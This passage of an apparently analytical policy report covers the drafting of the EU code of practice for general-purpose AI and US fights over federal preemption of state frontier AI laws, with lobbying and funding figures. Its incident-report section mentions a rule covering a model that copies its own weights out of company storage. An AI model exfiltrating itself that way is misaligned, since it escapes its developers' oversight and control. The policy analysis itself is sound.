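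The June bill drew on California's SB 1047 and its replacement came from SB 53, both of which advocacy groups had sponsored. Hochul replaced the more ambitious text with the one the groups had already compromised on, so the concessions they made to win Newsom's signature also weakened New York's law. Legislators have kept working on frontier AI. Illinois has since passed a frontier law too, written by Didech. *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement to pace frontier AI development*, a September 2026 release, asks AI companies for a verified agreement to slow down, which none of the three laws requires.

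## Independent experts as authors of the EU code of practice

The European Union (EU) appointed outsiders to write the code of practice for its AI Act, whereas outside organizations in California and New York needed a legislator to introduce their text and a governor to sign it. The Act, in force since August 2024, sets broad duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and the code explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, and several came from AI safety research. By the fourth version, the developers had weakened some of the experts' measures. The code's mandatory list of risks still included those that most worried AI safety researchers, but it no longer included discrimination.

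### How general-purpose models came into the act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI systems according to their use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants, for example, and almost none for spam filters. A model that could do either had no obvious place in this scheme. The Future of Life Institute responded that summer, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, by asking legislators to cover general-purpose systems. On December 6, 2022, six days after the release, the member states' governments agreed on a position that covered these systems, so they must have been discussing the idea well before ChatGPT came out.

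The institute's proposal therefore came early enough to have had influence, but the timing doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind. ChatGPT made the subject harder to avoid, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, credits the chatbot with putting general-purpose AI "squarely on the political agenda".

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with self-regulation through codes of conduct, and the institute campaigned against them. Negotiators settled the matter that December in a session of about 36 hours. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, the negotiators severely weakened most of the binding obligations and left important safeguards to a voluntary code.

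The act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. CSET (2025) gives the threshold for general-purpose models as 10^23 training operations and the threshold for systemic risk as 10^25. The first comes from Commission guidance. The second is in the act, which presumes that any model above it poses systemic risk.

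It isn't clear who proposed the 10^25 threshold. The negotiators chose a lower figure than the 10^26 in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues and in Biden's executive order, which was signed less than six weeks before their deal. Their figure probably also covered models already on sale. Outside researchers had done much to make compute thresholds respectable, but no evidence links any of them to this figure.

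### Why a voluntary code has legal weight

EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the details to European standards bodies. A company that follows these "harmonized" standards is presumed to comply with the law. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that this method would not work for the most capable models because the science was too new, few companies had the expertise, and the standards bodies could not finish before the duties began to apply in August 2025.

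Article 56 of the EU AI Act provides for a code of practice. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission that also enforces the rules the code covers, organizes the drafting. The office and a board of member states then assess the code, and the Commission may approve it and give it general validity across the EU.

No company has to sign the code. A company that doesn't must still obey the act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026, and must show that its own methods are good enough. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati, who works on the act at the think tank The Future Society, expect this to take much more work than following the code (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025). They also predict that American judges will treat the code as the standard of reasonable care when people sue over harm from AI. That prediction is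 untested, and both wanted a strict code.

The code gives signatories less certainty than a harmonized standard would, since according to its own text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies still had a reason to take part, because signing is the easier route to showing compliance and the Commission could write its own rules if the drafting failed. They also had leverage, because a code that no large developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that such a code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources".

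### The chairs and vice-chairs

According to CSIS, the AI Office at first wanted to draft the code behind closed doors but opened the process after public and political pressure. In July 2024 it invited anyone interested to apply. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on September 30. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, 21 percent came from industry, and 4 percent came from the companies that develop the models.

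The chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups wrote the text, and the participants could comment on it. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the rules for models with systemic risk.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical measures against risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
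| Governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Bengio, Rajkumar and Anderljung had all played a part in the earlier British or American cases, and Zacherl had worked at the British institute. Privitera, who runs a think tank in Berlin, had led the writing of the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chairs. Schaake was a former member of the European Parliament known for her work on digital rights.

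The AI Office said it chose them for expertise, experience, independence and balance of gender and geography, and it excluded people with financial interests. It has not explained individual choices. Like the British government before it, the AI Office had few experts outside the companies to choose from, so it was likely to pick people from this small community.

These experts drafted the code themselves, but they had to stay within the act, take legal advice from the AI Office and satisfy the Commission. Some of their ideas were already in the act, whose preamble mentions weapons, cyberattacks and the control of AI models.

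### What changed across the four texts

The chairs published drafts on November 14 and December 19, 2024, and on March 11, 2025. The final code followed on July 10, more than two months after the act's deadline of May 2.

| Measure | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Independent testing of models with systemic risk | Only if the developer can't show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Harder for developers to exempt themselves | Required, with two exemptions |
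| Risks that every signatory must assess | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | The same subjects, with automated AI research now part of loss of human oversight | Discrimination moves to an optional list | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation |
| Performance indicators | Planned | Included as examples | Dropped | None |

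The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) proposed that developers ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The text was rough, and the chairs asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

Developers answered that there were too few qualified assessors and that outside tests could become a de facto system of government approval. Other participants wanted stricter tests. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs explained both positions and narrowed the duty to use outside assessors. A developer that couldn't find an assessor after an honest effort could rely on its own staff, and it could reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase* calls this probably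 the most notable concession to industry in that draft. Organizations focused on long-term risks and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still wanted the tests to be mandatory.

The chairs then moved back toward those organizations' position. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered the March draft considerably weaker overall than the first but welcomed its tighter rules on external assessment. The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), made external evaluation the norm.

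A developer can skip it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on simple tests of relevant abilities and must not create any materially different danger. The reference can be a model that was on the market before July 2025, if there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company's new flagship is usually more capable than anything it sold before, so this exemption should mostly help smaller and cheaper models.

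The other exemption is for a developer that searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. This exemption is the weaker point, because a developer that offers poor terms may get few applicants. The chapter tries to prevent that by describing fair terms. Evaluators should normally have at least 20 business days to test the model and, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyze the evaluators' test data without their permission.

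Neither California's nor New York's final law requires audits, so the code goes further than both on this point. However, the code's evaluators can't stop a release. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself.

### Incident reports

The first draft asked developers to report serious incidents and near misses. In December the chairs only "encouraged" reports of near misses. They adopted the act's definition of a serious incident, which requires actual harm, and did not specify how many days developers had to report one.

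By July the chapter had deadlines for an initial report, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. Most of these deadlines follow the act's existing rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline in the code | Deadline in the act for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
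| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread breach of rights |

The five-day rule shows the chairs' own concerns most clearly. It covers cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's storage. AI safety researchers had long worried about this, and the act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention it. The Californian and New York laws require companies to report a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury.

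The chapter does not restore the separate duty on near misses. A developer only has to include them if they form part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. The chapter also requires developers to keep incident records for five years, up from 12 months in the December draft.

The publication requirement also became weaker. Under the November draft, developers were to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive parts removed. Under the final chapter, they are to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office gets the full documents. The public has a firmer right to read the framework under California's law, which allows redactions but has no such condition.

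### What the companies could do that others couldn't

The developers were a small minority in the plenary, and Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed them. But the AI Office also invited the developers to separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies these workshops on the grounds that the developers would have to follow the code, and promises transparency about what was discussed. CSIS had expected from the beginning that the real bargaining would happen in these workshops.

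Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their account on interviews with insiders and on leaked lobbying papers. Nearly half of the companies reportedly invited to the workshops were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The roughly 350 other organizations could not attend, and sources said these organizations never received the promised minutes. In their own meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft, when the organizers told them only minor changes were possible.

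The two groups also examined the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had a contract from Microsoft to promote its AI assistant in France, Intellera's owner was a partner of several developers, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had the largest technology companies among its paying members. An expert on public management told the groups that such ties were legal and not automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants organized meetings and summarized comments, which gave them some influence over what the chairs read but no vote on the text.

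The groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and many of their sources were anonymous, but their account of the workshops agrees with the Commission's description. In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati added that a few American companies had seen the latest version of the code when others had not, and called this a threat to the legitimacy of the whole process.

### The protest over fundamental rights

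The dispute over discrimination is the best evidence of what the companies gained. The December draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. It put privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images on a weaker list of additional risks to consider. In confidential papers, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be moved to the weaker list, and it was moved there in March.

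5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to the responsible EU commissioner, objected to the March draft. The foundation works on children's rights online, and the signers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Writers' Council and Article 19, which defends free expression. They complained that the draft had reduced fundamental rights and the sexual abuse of children to "potential considerations" in an appendix. Developers would choose which of these risks to examine, and external evaluators would look only at the ones chosen.

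The letter answered three arguments for the change:

- The chairs wanted compliance to be easy and pointed to safety frameworks that many companies already had. The signers replied that almost none of those frameworks dealt seriously with human rights or child abuse, so they were a poor model for the code.
- Some people argued that such harms arise in finished products and not in the underlying model. The signers replied that the way a developer trains a model affects them, and that the act covers the whole life of a model.
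- Others read the act as limiting systemic risks to those that come from unusually advanced abilities. The signers cited a letter from legislators who had negotiated the act and who rejected that reading.

The act partly supports both sides of the last argument. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. That fits help with making a biological weapon better than it fits biased answers, which a weaker model might also produce. But the definition also includes damage to fundamental rights.

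The protest had a partial effect. The final chapter still has only four risks that every signatory must assess, and discrimination isn't one of them. But developers must now also look for other risks, and they "will draw upon" a list that includes discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent. In March these had been risks for possible consideration. A developer can still conclude that none of them counts as systemic for its model.

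### Why advocates of action on catastrophic risk did better

The most obvious explanation for the code's content is that people who shared the safety organizations' concerns wrote it. This explains much of the detail, such as the rule on models that copy themselves. It doesn't explain why discrimination came off the mandatory list in March. Bengio and his fellow chairs had put it on the list in November, so they evidently did not set out to exclude it.

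The companies' preferences explain the change better. The leading developers had already promised to test for weapons, cyberattacks and often loss of control, partly because AI safety researchers had spent years persuading them to. A code that required these tests added relatively little to those promises. Tests for discrimination would have been a new obligation with an uncertain legal meaning, and Google and Microsoft lobbied against it directly. The chairs needed companies to sign and said openly that they were building on existing company frameworks, so the earlier voluntary promises gave catastrophic risks an advantage over discrimination before the drafting began.

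The companies fought external evaluation, which the AI safety researchers wanted, but it came back stronger after December. Developers also disagreed among themselves. *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on the website of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, complained that the March draft enshrined two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk. Amodei's support for mandatory outside tests made it harder for his competitors to call them impossible.

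The rights groups also had less time and more subjects to cover. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a nonprofit employee who said the technology companies had more people on their policy teams than all the civil society organizations combined. Some groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. Reporters Without Borders left in protest, while others stayed because they feared the code would be even weaker without them.

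The advocates of action on catastrophic risk and the rights groups were less opposed than the outcome suggests. The Future Society and Pour Demain, think tanks that work on the risks of advanced AI, signed the letter on children's and fundamental rights. The chairs could have kept discrimination on the list without removing anything else, although fewer companies might then have signed the code.

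Without the independent experts, the AI Office would probably have written the code in private with the companies, as it had first planned. The code would very likely still have covered weapons and cyberattacks, since the act's preamble and the companies' own frameworks did. The outside tests, the detailed conditions for evaluators and the five-day rule are the parts most likely to have been missing or weaker.

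### Who signed

By July 30, 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to sign the code, according to a summary of the drafting, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Cohere and IBM also appear on the Commission's list of signatories. Meta refused to sign. It had announced its refusal in February, months before the text was final, and had called the December draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper.

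xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as the website AI for Less Suffering reports from the Commission's page. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice fits what participants said about the negotiations. One told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

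The signatories have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the code. They therefore still have a regular forum for discussing what its general terms mean in practice. Much of the safety chapter depends on such terms, including "appropriate" and "adequately qualified".

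## Opposing federal preemption of state AI laws

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which is called preemption. One clause in a federal statute could therefore cancel both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the laws that outside organizations won in California and New York. The technology industry and its allies in Washington have pressed for preemption of state AI laws since May 2025, but Congress had not passed it in any form by December 4, 2026. Republican governors, state legislators and child-safety campaigners did most to stop the first attempt. AI safety organizations became more prominent later, when the proposals were aimed at laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

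### Four routes to preemption

- **A statute.** Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject. If it bars even stricter state rules, the federal law is a ceiling. If it displaces only weaker ones, the federal law is a floor.
- **Conditions on federal money.** Washington can refuse a grant to states that keep certain laws. A state that gives up the money keeps its law.
- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department or a company can ask a federal court to strike down a state law, for example because it unconstitutionally burdens trade between states.
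- **Implied preemption.** A federal law can displace a state law without mentioning it, for instance if nobody could obey both. An agency can announce that existing federal law already has this effect, but the courts decide whether it is right.

A president can try the last three without a new act of Congress, though he can attach conditions to federal money only where Congress has left him free to do so. Republicans first tried to pass a statute tied to federal money.

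### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on broadband and AI grants. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, the Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version.

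The condition gave opponents another argument. The bill contained $500 million of new money for AI, but Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) recounts how advocacy groups warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the entire $42 billion federal broadband program, BEAD.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal Republican opponent. On the last weekend of June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year pause that exempted laws protecting children and her state's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying musicians' voices without consent. But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Advocacy groups called this a loophole that would cost Tennessee the protections she was trying to save. Blackburn backed out on Monday night and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment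 to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

The victory was harder won than the margin suggests. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary by a writer worried about catastrophic AI risk, quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who said that Republican leaders arranged a unanimous vote to reunite their side after Blackburn's reversal upset their plans. He called the result "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. Cruz said that his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. The numbers support the claim that the fight was close, though losing sides often say so. Republicans held 53 seats. If the other 47 senators all voted to delete the provision, four Republicans would have had to join them, because an amendment fails on a tie. The night before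 the vote, a reporter counted three likely Republican defectors, one too few.

### Who stopped the moratorium

Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side. Legislators from all 50 states also objected. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the Republican governors. It also quotes Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide and who wrote to Congress with other bereaved parents. The populist commentators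 Steve Bannon and Mike Davis attacked the moratorium as a gift to technology giants, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

Cruz's concessions are the best clue to which of these people mattered. He offered exemptions for children and performers because Blackburn cared about both and he needed her vote. He offered nothing to people worried about catastrophic risk, whose bills would have remained unenforceable for five years. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, whose author had every reason to credit the AI safety movement, reports that almost nobody mentioned catastrophic risk aloud and that all the important opposition was Republican. It presumes, without offering evidence, that such worries had a large effect in the background.

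Some of the organizations behind the state frontier laws took part in opposing the moratorium, and Encode claims some of the credit. Anna Aurilio of Economic Security Project, the affiliate of an SB 53 sponsor, told Axios after the vote that advocates were already calling House Republicans to keep the provision out. The advocates were part of a coalition that included more than 100 consumer and children's groups. The moratorium would probably have failed even without the AI safety organizations, though it might well have passed if Blackburn and the Republican governors had not opposed it.

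### The defense bill and Executive Order 14365

Supporters of preemption tried again in November through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), they wanted to prevent regulation in New York and California. Trump publicly urged Congress to act, and major developers supported a single federal standard, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

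Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. It is less clear than it was in July which lawmakers had refused the measure. *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie's statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), credits state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. ARI had itself fought the measure and was praising its allies, but its list resembles the July coalition.

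Nine days later Trump took a route that needed no vote and signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directs the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The grounds, as quoted by the law firm NT Lakis, include that a law would "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce" or is preempted by existing federal regulations. The order also directs the Commerce Department to review state AI laws, and it bars states with "onerous" ones from BEAD's non-deployment funds, roughly the money left over once a state has paid for its networks.

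Nobody has stopped the order, but it cannot cancel a state law by itself, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued within days of its signing. The threat did not deter Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but Colorado may have had other reasons for the change.

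In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement on implied preemption. Under the statement, existing federal law would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. By the end of November no court had settled the question.

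### Utah's HB 286

In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286, a frontier AI bill. It resembled SB 53 and used the same thresholds. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to access. Employees who reported problems could have sued over retaliation.

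A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia has described it as a withdrawal. The accounts are compatible, since legislators often withdraw bills that their leaders will not bring to a vote.

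The letter had no legal force. It probably worked because the White House and the Utah Senate majority belonged to the same party. Many bills fail after a favorable committee vote, so HB 286 might have failed anyway, but nothing else in the record explains such a quick reversal.

Despite the quarrel, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5. He will join the state Senate, where his bill died, and plans to reintroduce the bill in the 2027 session.

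### The three-year freeze in the House draft

The White House followed the letter with a legislative framework on March 20. Under the framework, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their general laws against fraud and their laws protecting children, but they could not regulate AI development, which the administration regards as inherently interstate. This would spare the laws that child-safety campaigners and most governors cared about but preempt frontier safety laws, which regulate developers.

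Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a similar distinction in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on June 4. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. Unlike the moratorium, it paired this preemption with federal rules. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

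The AI safety organizations now objected in their own name. ARI had begun advertising in Massachusetts against Trahan's position days before the draft appeared. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought the federal rules too weak to justify preemption. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but advised Congress not to pass it as written, calling for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

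House Democrats also rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned Congress that the industry would use the provision to challenge many kinds of state laws in court. They feared that companies would stretch the word "development" to cover child-safety and consumer rules. Obernolte and Trahan had published the text as a draft for comment, and they did not introduce it in that form.

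### From a ceiling to a floor

On July 23 they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would not preempt state rules on the use of AI, the protection of minors or government purchasing.

This preemption was narrower, but it covered the laws that AI safety organizations had won. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws were safe.

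The bill also offered those organizations much of what they had lost in the states. Large developers would undergo a yearly independent audit, and the very largest would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records. The Commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI developers, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Purser also said the text had changed after "substantial engagement and feedback".

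An organization that cares mainly about catastrophic risk could reasonably accept this exchange. One federal law would cover every developer in the country, and Fiefia himself thinks Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But the exchange would be hard to reverse. A later administration could leave the verifiers unlicensed or never issue an emergency order, and states could not respond with their own audits. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, although a statute is harder to revoke. The bill reduces the danger of lax federal enforcement by letting state attorneys general opt in to enforcing it.

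On November 19, Trahan dropped the ceiling on state AI protections from her bill. Her new summary describes "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state to set its own safeguards.

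| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties offered |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-bill moratorium, June 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing AI rules, tied to federal grants | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on rules about AI development | Safety frameworks, audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ban on new duties for developers in three areas, with no end date in the summary | Safety frameworks, yearly audits, outside verifiers, emergency orders |
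| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only weaker state laws give way | The July duties, with wider incident reporting and new rules for AI systems that help to build their successors |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | States may adopt stronger protections | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency orders |

The election probably explains the timing of Trahan's change. On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may now advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Before the election she needed a Republican partner, and Republicans wanted the ceiling in a deal. Five months of objections better explain the direction of the change, since ARI, the Tech Oversight Project and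 the state lawmakers had all asked her to leave stronger state laws alone. "Floor preemption" is an old legal term, so her use of it does not show which of them persuaded her.

A federal floor may be difficult to apply. SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill's corresponding test was $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in spending on AI development. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI development spending would have the heavier duties only under California's law, while one with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have them only under the federal law. Whether California's law protects people more therefore depends on which company a judge considers, unless the statute tells courts to compare the laws clause by clause.

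A federal floor, which states could exceed, would do little to reduce the variety of state laws that the industry complains about. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption. CCIA's count also covers AI legislation of every kind. Only a few states have frontier AI laws, and California's and New York's are already very similar. Developers have also made their own proposals, including a draft bill from Anthropic that would override some state laws.

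### Blocking and enacting

Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of existing policy usually win, and the fight in Congress fits that pattern. Blocking preemption was easier than enacting it, which required the approval of both chambers and the president. In June 2025, opponents needed one Republican senator to change her mind, and in December they only had to make the measure too contentious to include in a must-pass bill. If preemption had passed, however, the AI safety organizations would have lost SB 53.

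Utah had no frontier law, so the White House also won there if nothing passed, and one letter was enough. Legislators in Democratic states were harder to sway. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed a broad AI law that month after CCIA asked him to veto it. One Republican state is a small sample, but it suggests that stopping preemption in Congress keeps the laws safety advocates already have and does little to help them win new ones where the president's party governs. Advocates will have more openings in 2027, when Democrats will hold 30 governorships and full control of six more states than before.

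The difficulty of passing federal legislation now works against the advocates in Washington. Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place. At a panel on December 1, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, while Executive Order 14365 has no expiry date.

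## Money, staff placements and the opposition they drew

Most outside organizations depend on donors, and the largest donor to several of them was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. From 2023, journalists and Republican senators cited its grants as evidence that a few rich people were steering AI policy. In 2025 technology investors and executives began spending heavily on elections, and a rival network that favors regulation soon formed. The two networks spent more than $117 million on the 2026 midterms.

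### Grants and lobbying budgets

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) lists the early grants. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021, and the two grants made up almost all of the center's funding. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million in late 2022. That year, Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million for a fellowship program that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. With RAND's roughly $16 million, these grants come to about $120 million over five years.

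Developers report their federal lobbying to Congress every quarter. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives third-quarter spending of $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, which brings their nine-month totals to $5.64 million and $3.75 million. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* puts Anthropic's largest quarter in 2025 at slightly above $1 million.

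The older technology companies spend more on lobbying. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Trade associations such as CCIA and NetChoice lobby separately.

The grants cover several years and pay for research on many subjects, including China and biosecurity. Lobbying reports leave out research and fellowships, which make up much of what the safety side's donors pay for. They also leave out whatever the companies spend on research and advertising. These figures therefore don't show that the safety side outspent the companies.

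Public First Action, a nonprofit co-founded by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI overlooked the group when he told reporters in October 2026 that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

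### Who pays for borrowed staff

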